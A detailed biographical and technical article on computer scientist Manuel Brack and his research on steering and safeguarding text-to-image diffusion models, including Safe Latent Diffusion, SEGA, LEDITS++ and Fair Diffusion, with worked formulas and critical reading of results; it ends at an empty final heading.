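# Manuel Brack: career and research on controlling generative image models

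## Education, posts and collaborators

Manuel Brack is a German computer scientist who works on text-to-image models, programs that produce an image from a written description, called the prompt. Most of his best-known work concerns controlling a trained model without retraining it, so that it adds something to a picture, leaves something out, or stops producing violent and sexual images that nobody asked for. According to his lab page, *Manuel Brack*, as it stood on 25 November 2026, he is an Applied Research Scientist in San Jose, California, at Adobe Firefly, the software company Adobe's line of generative models. He also has an adjunct post at hessian.AI, the artificial intelligence research centre of the German state of Hesse, where he leads the work on large generative models.

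Older web pages still list him in Germany. As of January 2026, Brack's lab page gave addresses at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), and its timeline listed no positions after 2025. DFKI's staff page, *Manuel Brack, M.Sc*, listed him at its Darmstadt office in November 2025.

### Career

Brack studied computer science at TU Darmstadt, where he took a bachelor's degree (2016 to 2020) and a master's with honours (2020 to 2022), then was a doctoral candidate in the machine learning lab (2022 to 2025). From 2023 to 2025 he was also a research scientist at DFKI, in its Darmstadt department for Foundations of Systems AI. He interned at Adobe Research in Seattle in 2023 and at Adobe Applied Research in San Jose in 2024, and joined the San Jose unit as a staff scientist in 2025. In early 2024 he co-founded Occiglot,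 a non-profit collective that develops open language models for European languages.

His first listed publication is about software security. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured how long security flaws remain in free and open-source software before being fixed. Because it is hard to find the exact change that introduced a given flaw, they used a rule of thumb that is accurate on average over a large sample. They estimated the average lifetime at about four years, but it varied widely between projects, with about two years for the browser Chromium and about seven for the encryption library OpenSSL. They also found that fuzzers, tools that feed a program random inputs to make it crash, had not significantly shortened the life of memory-related flaws. TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* records that the study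 covered 11 projects and came from the university's Telecooperation Lab, so it predates his work with the group described below.

Brack's own timeline omits his role in DataHub Europe, a platform for supplying companies with training data for AI models under European data protection law. The railway company Deutsche Bahn and the digital arm of the retail group Schwarz presented the platform in October 2024. TU Darmstadt's *AI expertise for innovative DataHub Europe project* (2024) names Brack and his colleague Patrick Schramowski as the scientists leading the project, which in context seems to mean Darmstadt's part of it. The Darmstadt researchers assessed the quality of the data and models, and contributed data-processing tools from Occiglot.

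CSAuthors' *Manuel Brack*, a computer-generated bibliography, lists at least 37 publications between 2022 and 2025. The number of separate works is lower, because the list includes the thesis and counts several papers as both preprints and published versions. The output is still high for a doctoral student, and it reflects how the Darmstadt group works. Its many members write many papers together, and the lead author varies from paper to paper.

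### The doctoral thesis

Brack defended his thesis, *Instructing Generative Image Models - From Semantics to Society*, on 7 April 2025. In it he argues that a text prompt alone does not give users control over what a model produces. Users lack what he calls semantic control because they cannot reliably determine which objects appear or how the scene is arranged. There is also an ethical problem, because models produce unsafe images and reproduce social biases that the user never requested.

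The thesis contributes new benchmarks and large empirical studies that measure the ethical problems, as well as a set of algorithms. MultiFusion lets a model accept prompts that mix languages and pictures, semantic guidance (SEGA) steers an image as the model generates it, and LEDITS++ edits existing photographs. Safe Latent Diffusion suppresses unsafe images, and Fair Diffusion counteracts biased ones.

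These share the idea that safety is a case of control in general. In Brack's account, a technique that changes the composition or style of a picture can also remove nudity or shift the proportion of women among pictures of doctors. This is practical because one mechanism does many jobs and nobody has to decide in advance, for all users, what counts as offensive. The drawback, which the abstract doesn't discuss, is that whoever runs the model controls the safeguard and can leave it off to get unsafe images.

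Kristian Kersting and Björn Ommer reviewed the thesis. Kersting, the head of the lab, also co-authored the papers behind the thesis. Ommer heads the Computer Vision & Learning Group at LMU Munich, according to MCML's *Research Group Björn Ommer*. His group developed the technique behind Stable Diffusion, the model Brack and his colleagues used for much of their work.

### The Darmstadt group

Brack's publications list several institutions, but those in Darmstadt largely amount to one research group, led by Kristian Kersting. According to his page, *Prof. Dr. Kristian Kersting*, he heads the Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AIML) lab at TU Darmstadt, has run DFKI's department for Foundations of Systems AI since 2022, and has been founding co-director of hessian.AI since 2020. Brack was a doctoral candidate in Kersting's lab, an employee of his DFKI department and, later, an adjunct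 at hessian.AI. A paper that lists DFKI, hessian.AI and the university together is therefore not evidence that three independent teams reached the same result.

Kersting became a professor at Darmstadt in 2017 and is known for his work on statistical relational AI, which combines logic with probability. Patrick Schramowski, the first author of the Safe Latent Diffusion paper, did more than Kersting to shape the research on image safety. He was a doctoral student in the lab from 2017 to 2023, joined DFKI in 2022 and now leads a research group there. On his page, he says he aims to find out how large models capture hidden knowledge and to use that knowledge to address ethical concerns. Much of Brack's safety work takes this approach. A model trained on a great deal of offensive material learns what such material looks like, and the methods use that knowledge to steer the model away from producing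 it.

Felix Friedrich, Brack's closest contemporary, wrote his doctorate under Kersting between 2021 and 2025 and is now a postdoctoral researcher at Meta's FAIR laboratory in Montreal. Brack co-authored eight of the fourteen selected publications on Friedrich's page, including the papers on SEGA, LEDITS++ and Fair Diffusion. Lukas Struppek and Dominik Hintersdorf, doctoral students who specialised in the security and privacy of generative image models, also co-authored several of the joint papers.

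Björn Deiseroth connects the group to Aleph Alpha, an AI company in Heidelberg. He was affiliated with both the company and TU Darmstadt when he co-wrote the Safe Latent Diffusion paper. He has continued to publish with the company's researchers, and co-wrote *Aleph-Alpha-GermanWeb* (Burns, Parcalabescu et al., 2026), a paper on improving German training text for language models.

Darmstadt and Aleph Alpha have ties beyond Deiseroth. Kersting is a seed investor in the company, according to PyCon DE's *Kristian Kersting*. In August 2024 the university and the company's research arm set up Lab 1141, a joint laboratory for safe and transparent generative AI, where the company funds doctoral positions. The number gives the alphabet positions of the letters in AA, for Aleph Alpha, and DA, for Darmstadt (Hütig, 2024, *Lab 1141 for safe and transparent GenAI*). Friedrich co-led the laboratory until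 2025. Brack's own timeline shows no post at Aleph Alpha or Lab 1141, and his link to the company is best described as co-authorship, chiefly on MultiFusion.

### Diffusion models and guidance

In the abstract of his thesis, Brack writes that the methods extend to "arbitrary neural network architectures". The steering methods apply somewhat more narrowly. They work by changing a formula in a technique called classifier-free guidance, so they need a model that uses it. Nearly all the leading open image generators of 2022 and 2023 did, and most of them were diffusion models.

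To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to an image and have a neural network estimate the noise they added. They repeat this over a very large collection of images, with amounts of noise ranging from slight to so much that nothing of the picture remains. To generate an image, the program starts from pure random noise. The network estimates the noise to be removed, the program subtracts a small part of that estimate, and the process repeats on the slightly cleaner result. Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) explain in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* that the steps are small because removing all the noise at once is too complex a problem. After a few dozen steps, the result is a new, clean image.

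To tie the image to a prompt, a second network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers. The first network uses these as an additional input when it estimates the noise.

Stable Diffusion, first released in August 2022, is a diffusion model of this kind that saves computation by working on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, instead of the pixels. A decoder then expands the finished latent into a picture. In the early versions, a 512 by 512 pixel image has a latent of only 16,384 numbers, which is small enough for an ordinary graphics card. The developers also published the trained network, so researchers outside the company could alter the noise estimate partway through generation, which a closed online service does not allow.

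The training images came from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion links to images on the web, each paired with its accompanying text. The German non-profit LAION published it in 2022. Automatic tools gathered the pairs, which were too numerous for anyone to look through them all. Brack and colleagues trace the bad behaviour of image models to such data, because a model that learns from an unfiltered sample of the web also learns its pornography, violence and prejudice. Schramowski and others also published Q16 in 2022, an image classifier for detecting a wide range of inappropriate content, which supplied labels for LAION-5B.

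Feeding the prompt to the network turns out to be too weak a push, and the images follow the text only loosely. Classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans described in 2022, strengthens it. (An earlier technique needed a separately trained classifier to do this, hence the name.) At every step the network makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The program takes the difference between them and exaggerates it:

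ε̃ = ε(zₜ) + g · [ε(zₜ, cₚ) − ε(zₜ)]

Here zₜ is the partly denoised latent at step t, and cₚ is the prompt p after the text encoder has turned it into numbers. ε(zₜ) is the noise estimate with an empty prompt, and ε(zₜ, cₚ) is the estimate with the real one. The guidance scale g sets how far to exaggerate the difference between the two estimates, and ε̃ is the combined estimate that the program uses.

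For one of the 16,384 numbers, the network might estimate 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, a difference of 0.10. With g = 1, the formula returns 0.30, the plain estimate with the prompt. With g = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, it returns 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, which is much further in the direction of the prompt. Very high settings produce garish colours and less variety.

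The same formula can keep things out of a picture. The user writes a negative prompt naming what the image should not show, and the program uses it in place of the empty prompt. The formula then exaggerates the difference between what the user wants and does not want. If the estimate for the negative prompt in the example is 0.40, the result is 0.40 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.40) = −0.35, which is past the wanted 0.30 and well away from the unwanted 0.40.

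Brack and colleagues consider negative prompts intuitive and easy to implement, but object that they give little control over how strongly the model suppresses the unwanted content. Multiplying out the formula gives the prompt a weight of g and the negative prompt a weight of −(g − 1), or 7.5 and −6.5 in the example. Because g sets both weights, a user who lowers it to soften the suppression also makes the image follow the prompt less closely. Negative prompts also affect the whole picture, including the parts that had nothing wrong with them, and in the researchers' comparisons they changed the original image more than SEGA did. Safe Latent Diffusion and SEGA both address this weakness by leaving the ordinary guidance in place and adding a separate term for the unwanted concept, with its own strength.

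## Suppressing inappropriate images: Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) is the main safety method Brack has worked on. At each generation step, it steers an image generator away from a written list of unwanted concepts. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues presented it in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) at CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences, along with a set of test prompts that other labs have since adopted. Schramowski and Brack contributed equally to the paper.

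### The problem in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion 1.4 often produces violent or sexual images when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Brack and his co-authors call this inappropriate degeneration. To demonstrate it, they used prompts that combined a country's name with the word "body", such as "japanese body". The wording is deliberately ambiguous, and a web search for such a phrase also returns charts of average body shapes and pictures of flags. They generated 100 images for each of 50 countries and counted the explicit nudes with NudeNet, a nudity classifier. On average, 35% of the images for a country were explicit, but for Japan the figure was over 75%.

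The training data has the same bias. Of the 100 training images that best matched "japanese body", 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

Stable Diffusion came with a filter that checks each finished picture and replaces a suspect one with a black image. In a June 2023 interview with Brack and Schramowski, CVPR Daily, the conference's newspaper, pointed out that a prompt as plain as "Asian woman" might trigger the filter and confuse the user. Website operators can also remove the filter. Schramowski and colleagues found that lexica.art, a site for finding and generating images, produced pictures that the filter would have blocked.

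### How the method works

Classifier-free guidance uses two noise estimates, and SLD adds a third for the text that lists the unwanted concepts. Brack described this text to CVPR Daily as "one static, very long text containing all the content we don't want". The default list has 20 terms, including hate, nudity, blood, drug use and weapons. Brack and his co-authors modelled it on the content policies of commercial generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E, and anyone running the model can edit the list. The extra estimate increases the computation at each step by roughly half.

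The program then subtracts a safety term, γ, inside the usual guidance formula:

ε̄ = ε(zₜ) + g · [ε(zₜ, cₚ) − ε(zₜ) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(zₜ, cₛ) − ε(zₜ)]

Here cₛ is the encoded list of unwanted concepts, and μ is a weight between 0 and 1. To compute μ for each number in the latent, the program subtracts the estimate for the list from the estimate for the prompt. If the difference is at or above a threshold, μ is 0 and the safety term does not change that number. Otherwise, μ is the size of the difference multiplied by a large scale factor and capped at 1.

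The paper gives this last step as max(1, |φ|), where φ is the difference times the scale factor, and the pseudo-code in the appendix repeats the formula. This would make 1 the smallest possible weight instead of the largest. It is almost certainly a misprint, because the authors write that they clip the weight to avoid spoiling the image, and the code in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of the method to another programming framework, caps it at 1.

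The following example uses the medium setting (threshold 0.01, scale 1,000) and a guidance scale g of 7.5. It leaves out momentum, which comes later.

| | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with empty prompt | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Estimate with user's prompt | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Estimate with unwanted list | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Prompt minus list | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Weight μ | 1 | 0 |
| Safety term γ | 0.20 | 0 |
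| Combined estimate | −0.55 | 0.95 |

For the first value, the difference is below the threshold. Its size times the scale is 100, which the cap reduces to 1, so the combined estimate is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55. The second value stays at 0.95, as it would without SLD. The formula as printed would give the first value a weight of 100 and a combined estimate of about −149, which would ruin the image.

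A negative prompt would have changed the first value to −0.35, so where SLD acts, its effect is about as strong as a negative prompt's. Unlike a negative prompt, it leaves many values unchanged.

The way it selects them is fairly crude, because the test only checks which of two estimates is larger. The authors describe the threshold as picking out the values where the prompt would lead towards unwanted content, but it can miss some of them. Suppose the estimates were 0.20 with the empty prompt, 0.10 with the user's prompt and 0.05 with the list. The prompt and the list would both pull the value down, yet the program would not intervene.

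Two further adjustments, a warm-up and momentum, control when SLD acts and how strongly. During the warm-up, which lasts for the first 10 of about 50 steps at the medium setting, the program calculates the safety term but doesn't apply it. These early steps settle the composition of the picture, so a later intervention mostly changes details. Momentum is a running average of past safety terms that builds up during the warm-up. The program adds a fraction of this average to the current term. If the safety term for the first value above came to 0.20 at every step, momentum would have raised it to about 0.29 by the time SLD began to act. SLD therefore corrects content more strongly if it has been forming since the start.

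The authors propose four settings, because a professional artist and a four-year-old need different safeguards. The weak setting removes superficial blood splatters and the nudity in plainly pornographic images, but may leave a nude in an oil painting. The medium one tends to put a nude figure in a bikini, and the stronger ones in something more like a dress. The maximum setting has no warm-up and a threshold so high that the program alters nearly every value. Its formula is then almost the same as that of a negative prompt, which fits the authors' observation that the two often change an image to a similar degree.

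### Results on the I2P test

To measure the effect, the authors built Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 real user prompts. They searched lexica.art for 26 words and phrases, such as "bullying" and "vandalism", and collected the prompts behind the first 250 images for each. After removing duplicates, they sorted the prompts into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity.

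Perspective API, a tool that scores the toxicity of text, rated only 1.5% of the I2P prompts toxic, and the score was only weakly related to how many inappropriate images a prompt produced. A filter for bad words would therefore miss most of these prompts. Because lexica.art matches search terms to images, the authors in effect chose prompts that had already produced a picture resembling the search term. I2P therefore measures how a model handles risky prompts, but not how often an ordinary user would see inappropriate images.

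The authors generated ten images per prompt at each setting and used two classifiers to check them for inappropriate content. Q16, which covers inappropriate content in general, was trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated from immoral to moral. Those photographs included hardly any nudity, so the authors added NudeNet and counted only exposed genitals. An image counted as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it.

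| Safeguard | Warm-up steps | Scale | Threshold | Flagged on I2P | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | 18% | – |
| SLD, weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| SLD, medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| SLD, strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| SLD, maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% | 18.76 |

At its maximum setting, SLD cut the share of flagged images by more than three quarters. The authors write that SLD suppresses more inappropriate content than negative prompts do, but this holds only for the two stronger settings. The medium setting, which is the default in the group's own software, ml-research's *Safe Latent Diffusion*, did no better than a negative prompt, and the weak setting did much worse.

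Some prompts produce flagged images much more often than average, even with the safeguard on. In a random draw of 25 prompts, the worst can be expected to yield 96% flagged images without a safeguard and 60% at the maximum setting.

Schramowski and colleagues assume that most of the 9% of images still flagged at the maximum setting were harmless, and put the classifiers' false positive rate at about 9%. If the classifiers wrongly flag 9% of harmless images and miss no inappropriate ones, the true shares of inappropriate images would be about 33% without a safeguard and 4% at the strong setting. SLD would then be more effective than the table suggests, but the test could hardly tell a very good safeguard from a perfect one.

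The method, the test prompts and Q16 all come from the same group, so independent tests are important. Zhao, Chen and colleagues compared SLD with their own method, which uses a language model to rewrite risky prompts, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025). On the sexual prompts in I2P, the share of unsafe images fell from 32% without a safeguard to 21%, 15%, 12% and 8% at SLD's four strengths. Schramowski and colleagues had found a similar drop, from 35% to 23%, 14%, 9% and 6%, so the main result holds up well. On prompts written to defeat safeguards, Zhao and colleagues found existing methods much less reliable than their own.

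SLD also reduced the bias in the "country body" test but did not remove it. At the strong setting, the average share of explicit images fell from 35% to 9.25%, and Japan's fell to 12%. Countries with a high share before SLD still tended to have a high share afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.52). Schramowski said in Computer Vision News' *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) that for Asian women they had to move far away from the prompt to avoid nudity completely.

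### The cost in image quality

The authors conclude that SLD has no adverse effect on overall image quality. Their own measurements give reason to doubt it.

One of these is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large batch of generated images with a batch of real photographs. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and FID measures how much the average and spread of those numbers differ between the two batches. The prompts were captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. FID rose from 14.43 without SLD to 18.76 at the maximum setting, which is 30% worse. Since the captions are mostly harmless, this increase reflects lower quality in ordinary pictures that needed no correction.

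The authors reply that FID does not always match what people prefer, so they ran a user study. Paid workers saw pairs of images, one made with SLD and one without, and could prefer either or say they were indifferent. They judged SLD's image "better or equal" in quality 62% to 64% of the time, and in its match to the prompt 59% to 61% of the time. The authors read this as a slight preference for SLD. But these totals include ties, and choosing at random among the three answers would give 67%, so the totals alone can't show a preference.

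An appendix gives better support. As the setting became stronger, workers shifted from having no preference on image quality towards preferring SLD's images. The authors suggest this was because the images became more cheerful, for example by showing happy pets. If so, the workers were partly rating the images' content rather than their quality.

Zhao and colleagues found a larger loss. In their test, FID rose from 17.04 without SLD to between 21.01 and 29.74 with it, and was worst at the maximum setting. Their own method had an FID of 15.89 and made 92.7% of the sexual prompts safe, slightly more than the 91.8% for SLD at its maximum. MACE, a method that erases concepts from the model, achieved 92.0% with an FID of 16.52. SLD suppresses nearly as much as these newer methods, but by this measure it does more damage to harmless images.

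### Should developers filter the training data?

Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all unwanted material from the training data, because SLD depends on what the model has learned about it. They assume that a model without this knowledge would be harder to steer. They still want developers to curate the data where it creates biases like the one about Japanese women.

Brack and colleagues took up the argument later in 2023 in a follow-up study subtitled "Can there be Value in Reflecting the World's Ugliness?" They tested 11 image models on I2P, generating over 1.5 million images. Instead of SLD, they used negative prompts and SEGA, the group's more general steering method, which they tuned to change images about as much as SLD's strong setting.

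Every model produced inappropriate images, at rates from 31% to 55%. One prompt contained the word "happy" and still led to disturbing faces. Negative prompts reduced the range to 6% to 40%, and SEGA reduced it to 4% to 27%. MultiFusion, which uses the same image generator as Stable Diffusion 1.4 but a more capable text encoder, had the lowest rates. Brack and colleagues infer that steering works better when the encoder better captures the meaning of the listed unwanted concepts.

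Their main evidence on filtering comes from Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had removed much of the sexual material from its training images. On sexual prompts, 23% of its images were flagged, compared with 29% for the unfiltered version 1.4. Steering version 1.4 with SEGA reduced the flagged share to 5%.

The same results also count against the authors' assumption that filtering makes a model harder to steer. With SEGA, the filtered versions 2.0 and 2.1 did slightly better than the unfiltered one, at 4% and 3%. The test isn't conclusive, because the filtering was incomplete and did not cover the text encoder's training data. But it gives no reason to choose between the two safeguards, and Schramowski and colleagues had found that SLD and filtering worked best together.

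Zhao and colleagues found filtering far more effective. In their test, only 9% of the images version 2.1 produced from the sexual prompts were unsafe, about the same as with SLD at its maximum setting, and its FID was slightly better than that of version 1.4. Brack and colleagues had measured 22% for the same version. Different ways of judging the images may explain some of this gap.

Brack and colleagues also argue, more practically, that a developer cannot retrain a model for every definition of what is offensive, because people disagree and their standards change. They make a similar objection to fine-tuning a trained model to forget a concept. In *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) add that forgetting can damage related, harmless concepts. After one such method had removed violence, a prompt for a chef slicing meat produced a picture without the knife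 or the meat. Like SLD, their own method leaves the model unchanged, but it steers the model towards a safe alternative such as "full clothing", while SLD only steers away from the unwanted content.

Filtering has the advantage of being much harder to undo than SLD, which a user can disable by setting one parameter to zero. Schramowski and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could reverse the guidance to build a model that produces mainly inappropriate images.

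### Censorship and differing norms

The list of unwanted concepts can contain anything, including political symbols or the name of a protest movement. Schramowski and colleagues recognise that people could use techniques like theirs to censor image models, and strongly urge anyone who uses SLD to state openly what it suppresses. The software helps a little by returning the active list with every image, but the list goes to the operator, who can decide not to tell the users.

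The authors also accept that I2P covers only some kinds of offensive content and that people's views on these differ. The model learned what counts as inappropriate from the people represented in its training data, and Q16 learned it from American raters. The default list is also debatable, because it includes blood, suffering and weapons, which are ordinary subjects for a medical illustrator or a war photographer.

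*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), a later project, lets the operator write the standard down. Brack, Lukas Helff and Felix Friedrich contributed equally. It is built from vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Given a picture and a written policy, LlavaGuard returns a rating of safe or unsafe, a category and a short explanation. It does not steer image generation. The default policy has nine categories, including weapons or substance abuse, animal cruelty, and disasters or emergencies. An operator can change the rules for each, for example to allow pictures of cannabis in a country where it is legal.

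An unmodified vision-language model tended to describe the picture correctly but ignore the policy. To correct this, the researchers took images labelled unsafe, changed the policy to permit their category, and trained the model to classify them as safe. The full dataset has 5,466 examples, with human labels and machine-written explanations. The researchers trained two versions, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and report that LlavaGuard was more accurate than other safeguards and better at following a changed policy. LlavaGuard can check both training data and the output of image generators.

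Helff and colleagues cite new AI rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States as a reason to make such policies adjustable. Brack does not appear to have commented publicly on wider AI risks or on how governments should regulate AI. His published views on safety concern generated images, the data behind them and the people who decide what a model may show.

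## Steering, editing and fairness in image generation

The list in Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) can include any concept, and a program can steer image generation towards a concept as easily as away from it. In *The Stable Artist*, Brack, Schramowski and colleagues (2022) used this to turn the safety method into a general editing tool that could suppress or strengthen any number of concepts at once.

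In one demonstration, they started from "a crowded boulevard" and gradually removed the people and the trees, separately, until none were left. They also tried abstract ideas. Adding "carbon emissions" to a picture of a car made the car look much older, and reducing "safety" turned it into a convertible. They saw such edits as a way to find out what a model associates with a word.

The preprint still used SLD's rule for choosing which numbers in the latent to change. Brack, Friedrich and colleagues replaced that rule in *SEGA* (2023), the version they presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

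### How semantic guidance isolates a concept

Semantic guidance (SEGA) addresses a common frustration. A user who likes a portrait and adds "with glasses" to the prompt often gets a different person in a different room. SEGA keeps the prompt and the starting noise as they were, and adds a separate term, γ, to classifier-free guidance:

ε̄ = ε(zₜ) + g · [ε(zₜ, cₚ) − ε(zₜ)] + γ

ψ = ε(zₜ, cₑ) − ε(zₜ)

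γ = s · ψ where |ψ| is at or above its λ-th percentile, and 0 elsewhere

Here cₑ is the encoded name of the concept, and ψ is the change this name makes to the noise estimate. To remove a concept, the program reverses the sign of ψ. The edit scale s sets the strength of the edit. The guidance scale g multiplies γ in SLD but not here, because γ is outside the square brackets.

The percentile λ isolates the concept by setting how many of the 16,384 differences in ψ are kept. The differences roughly follow a bell curve, with most close to zero. Brack and colleagues found that the largest ones, in the two tails, are enough to produce the concept. Keeping 1% to 5% usually works, and keeping about 10% can change the style of a whole picture. Discarding the rest leaves most of the image unchanged.

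Because this selection rule compares the concept with the empty prompt instead of the user's prompt, SEGA also detects places that SLD's test misses, where the prompt and the concept change the image in the same direction, as long as the concept's effect is strong enough.

To combine concepts, the program calculates a γ for each, with its own strength, percentile and warm-up, and takes their weighted sum. These terms are sparse, so they rarely change the same numbers. If two unrelated concepts each change a random 5% of the 16,384 numbers, they will have only about 41 in common.

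SEGA's standard example turns a king into a queen. The prompt is "a portrait of a king", and SEGA steers away from "male" and towards "female". The numbers below are invented, using g = 7.5, s = 5, and a weight of 1 and a cut-off of 0.10 for each concept. They leave out momentum, which SEGA adopts from SLD.

| | A value in the face | A value in the background |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with empty prompt | 0.20 | 0.20 |
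| Estimate with "a portrait of a king" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Estimate with "male" | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Estimate with "female" | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| ψ, away from "male" | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| ψ, towards "female" | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Sum of both γ terms | −1.50 | 0 |
| Combined estimate | −0.55 | 0.95 |

Both differences pass the cut-off in the face and lower the value from 0.95 to −0.55. Neither passes it in the background, so the value from ordinary guidance is unchanged there.

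The case for keeping only the tails is empirical. The paper derives a similar formula from probability theory, but the derivation assumes exact noise estimates, which the authors acknowledge a real network does not guarantee.

### Tests of SEGA

In their main experiment, Brack and colleagues generated 250 faces with Stable Diffusion and edited ten attributes, such as glasses, a beard or a smile. Annotators judged whether the attribute was present. In 1,922 attempts to add an attribute to a face that lacked it, SEGA succeeded in 95.0% of the cases on which most annotators agreed. The weakest results were for baldness (82.1%) and bangs (82.7%). The researchers suspect that many annotators, who were not native English speakers, did not know the word "bangs". Removing an attribute worked in 92.1% of 420 cases.

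They also applied four edits at once to test whether concepts interfere with one another. All four succeeded in 90.7% of images for one combination and 75.6% for another. The authors conclude that there is no interference. But if the edits were independent, the success rates of the single attributes would imply about 95% and 85%. The samples were only 55 and 45 faces, so the shortfall may be chance, but they are also too small to rule out some interference.

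A second study compared SEGA with three other methods on four kinds of task.

| Method | Several edits at once | Small changes | Style | Removing objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEGA | 80% | 91% | 90% | 30% | 73% |
| Composable Diffusion | 35% | 72% | 100% | 35% | 61% |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 35% | 68% | 65% | 5% | 43% |
| Disentanglement | 35% | 65% | 65% | 0% | 41% |

SEGA's lead comes from its results on small edits and multiple edits. Composable Diffusion, which also combines several noise estimates, did slightly better on style and removal. But when both methods succeeded, users found SEGA's image closer to the original in 83% of comparisons. Removal scores were low partly because a method failed if it reduced the number of objects without removing them all.

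### Editing photographs with LEDITS++

SEGA edits a picture by generating it again from the same starting noise. A photograph has no starting noise, so an editing method must first find noise that would generate it. *LEDITS++* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at CVPR 2024, presented a fast way to do this. Brack, Felix Friedrich and Katharina Kornmeier contributed equally, and Brack did part of the work as an intern at Adobe.

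The method relies on a type of generation that adds a little fresh random noise after each denoising step. The program first makes a series of copies of the photograph, each noisier than the last. For each step it then works out what fresh noise would lead from the noisier copy to the cleaner one:

nₜ = (xₜ₋₁ − μₜ) / σₜ

Here xₜ₋₁ is the cleaner copy, μₜ is the model's prediction of it from the noisier copies, and σₜ is the amount of fresh noise that the step normally adds. The result, nₜ, corrects the error in the model's prediction. If the program stores these corrections and replays them, it recovers the photograph exactly, apart from rounding. Older techniques searched for a single starting noise, and small errors built up over the steps.

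To edit the photograph, the program replays the steps and adds a SEGA-style term for each instruction, confined to the area where two masks overlap. The first mask comes from the network's attention layers, which link words to regions of the image. It finds the right object, but only on a coarse 16 by 16 grid. The second keeps the largest noise differences, as SEGA does, and follows outlines much more precisely. On a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects, the overlap matched the objects clearly better than either mask alone.

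The authors timed the method against its rivals on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured how far each strayed from the original photograph.

| Method | Time per edit (seconds) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| LEDITS++ | 1.78 | 0.00 |
| SDEdit | 2.10 | 0.81 |
| Edit-friendly DDPM | 10.36 | 0.00 |
| DiffEdit | 27.65 | 0.13 |
| Pix2Pix-Zero | 56.78 | 0.20 |
| Imagic | 349.98 | 0.58 |

Imagic is slow because it retrains the model on every photograph, but it was one of the strongest editors of the time. Brack and his colleagues therefore compared LEDITS++ with it in their main test of quality, which used TEdBench, a set of 100 images with written instructions. When both methods used Stable Diffusion 1.5, users judged 75% of the LEDITS++ edits successful, against 55% for Imagic. When each used a stronger model, LEDITS++ scored 84% and Imagic 83%. The second comparison is weak evidence about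 the methods themselves, because the models differed and Imagic's developers had selected its images.

Brack and colleagues also corrected the benchmark and extended it to 120 entries, adding multiple edits and object removal, which suit their own method. These changes hardly affected the gap on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (79% versus 58%).

LEDITS++ is limited to what the underlying model can generate. It failed to make a giraffe sit, for example, because Stable Diffusion rarely manages that pose. It also preserves the surroundings better than the identity of the edited object, so an instruction such as "a standing cat" may produce a different cat. Imagic tends to keep the cat and change the background. These results rank LEDITS++ only against the methods of its time, and image editing has advanced since.

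### Fair Diffusion

SEGA can change the apparent gender of a person while leaving the rest of the picture mostly unchanged. In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) used this to control the make-up of a set of images. The journal version, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, appeared online in August 2024 and in a 2025 issue of *AI and Ethics*.

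A user sets a target, such as equal numbers of men and women among firefighters, and stores it in a lookup table. When a prompt contains the word "firefighter", the program chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to steer the image towards "female person" and away from "male person" or the reverse. For a 70/30 split, the user changes the odds. The program does not check what the model would have generated without steering or keep count of earlier images.

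Brack and his co-authors first audited Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 150 occupations. They found 1.83 million matching images in its training data, generated 250 images per occupation, and used the FairFace image classifier to label each face male or female. In the training data, 86 occupations leaned male and 64 leaned female. They counted a share of women between 46% and 54% as fair, and only about 5% of the occupations were close to balance.

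They then compared the generated images with the training data. The images were further from balance than the data in 56% of occupations, closer to it in 22%, and within four percentage points of the data in the other 22%. The model therefore does more than copy its data, but they could not trace the shift to any one component. One possible source is the text encoder, CLIP, which also associated men with science and engineering and women with the arts and caregiving.

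With Fair Diffusion, the median share of women fell within the fair range for both the occupations that had leaned male and those that had leaned female. Individual occupations still varied, which the authors attributed partly to gender not being binary and partly to odd cases such as "dishwasher", which often produced the appliance. Chance must also play a part, since about a fifth of the occupations would fall outside the range if each one's result came from 250 tosses of a fair coin.

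Fair Diffusion also worked on three other image models, and it could balance age. Stable Diffusion mostly generated people who looked between 20 and 39. With Fair Diffusion, three age groups each made up about a third of the people generated.

### Who sets the target

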